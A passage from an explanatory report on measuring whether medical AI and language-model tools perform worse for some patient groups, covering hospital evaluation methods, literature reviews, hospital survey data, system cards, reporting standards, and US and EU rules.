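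A hospital that uses a tool to listen to appointments and draft doctors' notes is better placed to find out, because it has the drafts, the doctors' corrections, and records of each patient's age and language. But it can be badly misled if it uses the obvious measure, how often doctors correct a draft. For example, doctors might correct 12% of notes from appointments in English and only 8% from those with an interpreter, which would make the tool look better for patients who need interpreters.

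To check, the hospital could have independent clinicians compare a random sample of draft notes from each group with the recordings. They might find serious errors in 15% of the drafts from appointments in English and 30% of those from appointments with an interpreter. If every correction fixed one of these faulty drafts, doctors caught 80% of them from appointments in English but only 27% from appointments with an interpreter. The tool would be producing faulty drafts twice as often for patients who need interpreters, and doctors would be missing most of those drafts, perhaps because these appointments leave less time for checking.

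The same approach works for a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Reviewers should grade both the draft and the reply the doctor sent, because a bad draft does no harm if the doctor rewrites it. They should also grade drafts that the doctor ignored, because if doctors discard most drafts for patients who write in Spanish, the few they send may look excellent.

To learn whether the tool helps or harms patients, the hospital would also need a comparison group, because older patients will return to the emergency department more often than younger ones even without the tool. The hospital could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, then compare its effect on return visits for older patients with its effect for younger ones. As in the trials of chatbot users, detecting a difference between those effects takes far more patients than detecting an overall effect, so a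 single hospital may need to pool its results with others.

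## Surveys of how often results are reported by group, and what rules require

Most published tests of medical language models don't check whether the results differ between groups of patients. A 2024 review in JAMA covered 519 studies published up to February of that year. Inside Precision Medicine reports that only 5% of them used real patient data. About 95% of the studies measured accuracy, while 82 (15.8%) looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. The reviewers counted those three together, so the 82 could include studies that checked only for offensive language.

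*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials. The share using real patient data is much higher than in the JAMA review, though the two reviews may have defined such data differently.

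At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30, far too small for comparing groups. If a model is 80% accurate on 30 patients, half of them older, the margin of error for each half is about 20 percentage points.

### How many studies examine fairness

Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, searched for studies up to June 2025. They found 278 that explicitly assessed bias and 757 that evaluated a medical use of a language model without doing so, which means roughly 27% assessed bias. The percentage is approximate because the review's screening numbers are hard to reconcile. They report screening "more than 1,800" titles and abstracts, then assessing 3,664 full articles.

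The rates were much lower in psychiatry (11.7%), oncology (9.8%) and radiology (6.5%). If the studies in these specialties are among the same 1,035, about 35% of the rest assessed bias. Many of those that did may be papers written specifically about bias, which would make the 27% a poor guide to how often an ordinary test of a medical tool checks for it.

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, placing 37.7% of 247 studies under "fairness and inclusiveness". But the terms they used to identify this category included "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study that asked doctors whether a chatbot's answers were concise could count as a study of fairness.

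Reviews of narrower topics found far fewer checks. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* covers systems that look up documents before answering and reports that two of 67 studies considered fairness. Only one of those two concerned demographic bias; the other compared the system's performance across 32 personality configurations. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reports that two of 40 studies included subgroup analysis.

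| Review | Studies | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 | "Fairness and inclusiveness", including conciseness | 37.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,035 | Any explicit assessment of bias | 26.9% |
| JAMA review | 519 | Fairness, bias or toxicity | 15.8% |
| Pediatrics review | 40 | Any subgroup analysis | 5.0% |
| Pediatrics review | 40 | Fairness analysis across patient subgroups | 2.5% |

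The share is lower in reviews whose definitions are closer to disaggregated evaluation. Definitions don't account for all of the differences, because the reviews also cover different fields and periods. Even the 27% includes identity swaps, which don't measure accuracy for real members of a group.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reports that only 24 of 187 studies tested more than one language. Another 48 didn't give enough detail to show where their data came from.

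### Where medical AI lost its advantage over clinicians

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (PLOS Digital Health, 2026), Chen, Li and Lin compared AI with clinicians in 171 studies covering 209,772 patients. The analysis covers systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. Most did one task, such as finding cancer on a scan, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to language models.

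| Where the system was tested | AI accuracy | Clinician accuracy | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |
| The country or city where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

This is good evidence that a hospital shouldn't assume a system will keep its advantage in a new place. It is weaker evidence that the new patients caused the drop, because the studies in the two rows may cover different diseases and systems.

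The results by race are harder to interpret because the researchers inferred race from the country when a study didn't report it, so the comparison is partly between countries. AI scored higher than clinicians among white and Asian patients (82.0% to 78.1%), but the two were about equal among Black and multiracial patients (79.7% and 79.2%).

In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. The researchers call AI's performance in underrepresented groups comparable to clinicians' because the differences were not statistically significant. But only about eight of the studies came from lower-middle-income countries, so a real deficit of 5.5 points could easily go undetected. None came from low-income countries.

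They also suggest that AI may only be matching a lower standard of care in places with few specialists. That may be true in general, but it doesn't fit this comparison, where clinicians were more accurate than in any other group the researchers examined.

Poor reporting limited the analysis. The researchers found 510 studies of systems in use but had to exclude 339 because they lacked adequate demographic or performance data. Of the remaining 171, only 83 reported how many patients were men and how many were women.

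### Whether hospitals test AI tools on their own patients

The best figures on hospitals come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the US health department. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals responded, or 51% of those eligible. The questions about testing covered predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and the results below are for the hospitals that used it:

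| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Published figures disagree because some count hospitals that tested any of their models, while others count only those that tested most of them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) reports that only 44% of hospitals tested for bias locally. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* gives the same figure for 2023. This matches the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Another 29% tested a few or some.

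These figures probably overstate how much hospitals know about subgroup failures. One person, usually the head of IT, answers for the whole hospital, and "tested for bias" could mean anything from a large study to a quick check of 50 patients. In 2024, 21% of the hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to report testing, so their patients may be the least protected.

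Hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which includes language models, quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded appointments, at 73% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI without consistently testing their predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, examined whether hospitals checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias and after deployment. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 33% did none of these, and 28% of those hospitals already used generative AI in their records system. The figures imply that about 23% of hospitals using both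 kinds of AI did not consistently test their predictive models.

The American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire includes a question about what share of a hospital's generative AI tools the hospital has tested for bias, and gives "bias in generated text" and "different usefulness across subgroups" as examples. A hospital could count a tool as tested after searching its notes for stereotypes, without checking whether the notes are less accurate for patients who need interpreters. Separate questions about the two kinds of bias would be more informative.

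### What developers' system cards measure

Developers' own reports have the same ambiguity. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, included scores on BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone and asks who was uncomfortable using it. If the description doesn't make this clear, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

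A BBQ score for the "age" category comes from questions about old and young people, so it doesn't measure how accurate a model is for old and young users. For example, a model could avoid the stereotype that a grandfather is bad with phones and still misunderstand a real grandfather who describes his chest pain vaguely.

The newer GPT-5.6 card includes OpenAI's test of user names, which comes closer because it concerns the person asking. But the test only swaps the name that signals the user's identity, so it can't measure accuracy for real members of each group.

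The GPT-5 card includes one useful breakdown by group, which is accuracy by language. OpenAI had professional translators translate a set of exam questions into more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and published a score for each. The scores measure accuracy on exam questions rather than on users' messages. A similar table for age or education would require questions from people in each group, because translating an exam can't reproduce how a 75-year-old describes an illness.

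### What reporting standards ask for

Several voluntary standards call for researchers to report results by group. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, includes performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. TRIPOD-LLM, published in January 2025, adapts the approach to language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study.

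STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations from December 2024 on the data used in health AI. It recommends that dataset publishers describe who is in the data and who is missing. It also recommends that people who use a dataset to build or test a system identify the groups at risk of harm and check how well the system works for those groups.

Hospitals also have a voluntary standard. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI use in June 2026. The certification covers five areas, one of which is reducing risk and bias.

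Standards like these make missing results easier to notice, but a study can follow a checklist and still be uninformative. For example, a researcher could test 15 older and 15 younger patients and report no significant difference. This counts as reporting results by subgroup, but a sample that small can reliably detect only a large difference. Journals could make this weakness obvious by asking for the smallest gap the study was able to detect.

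### Binding rules in the United States

US federal rules focus on preventing discrimination and informing customers, and they don't generally require developers to publish a language model's accuracy by group.

Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, healthcare providers that receive federal money may not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A provider could make these efforts without calculating an error rate for each group.

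A separate rule, HTI-1, covers companies that sell certified medical records software. From January 2025, it required them to give customers information about the predictive tools they supply, including available measures of validity and fairness. Patients and outside researchers may never see this information. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements.

The Food and Drug Administration has more direct influence over AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers test performance in subgroups, but guidance isn't binding. General chatbots and tools that only draft notes usually aren't regulated as medical devices.

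The clearest US requirement to publish results by group applies to hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a yearly independent audit and a public summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the highest rate is 30%, for white men, and the tool selects 24% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.8.

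That ratio compares selection rates and doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the rejected women were less qualified or the tool overlooked good candidates. But the law shows that a government can require intersectional results. It lets auditors leave out small groups, meaning any category with less than 2% of the data.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to report accuracy by group. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many healthcare applications, as Matsuoka and colleagues note. Systems for emergency triage, hiring and marking students' work are also covered. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias, and their technical documentation must cover accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used. Their instructions to customers must also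 describe performance for such groups "when appropriate".

Those two words leave developers a lot of discretion, and neither document has to be public. The rules also apply to systems with a particular purpose. A company that sells a triage tool built on a language model would have to document the tool, but the developer of a general chat model has different duties, which don't include publishing accuracy by user group.

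The original deadlines for the high-risk rules were August 2026 for uses such as hiring and triage, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. This timetable and the American HTI-1 rule have both been under revision, so a company should check the current official text before relying on either.

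### Reasons for not reporting by group

The most common practical obstacle to reporting results by group is missing demographic labels. But a chat developer needs labels only for enough volunteers whose conversations experts can grade.

Detecting a gap between 90% accuracy in one group and 85% in another takes about 680 answers per group, or about 2,700 for four groups. Grading them would take a doctor about 230 hours at five minutes each, which is little work for a company whose model serves millions of people.

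Privacy is a better reason to limit the data a developer collects than to withhold group scores it already has. Publishing one score for thousands of women over 65 reveals nothing about any of them. The risk comes from storing sensitive details and from reporting on very small groups. A developer can reduce it by deleting the details after the test and leaving out groups below a minimum size. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, when other data wouldn't be enough.

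A hospital with 15 interpreted appointments a month can't precisely measure a note-drafting tool's accuracy for those patients. The company that sells the tool could measure it much more precisely by pooling appointments from many hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals using generative AI had tools from an outside developer other than their records company, so many hospitals may be using the same products. If 200 hospitals each contributed 15 interpreted appointments, the company would have 3,000 to sample from. It should still report how much the results vary between hospitals, since a good average could hide a hospital where the tool works badly with its interpreters.
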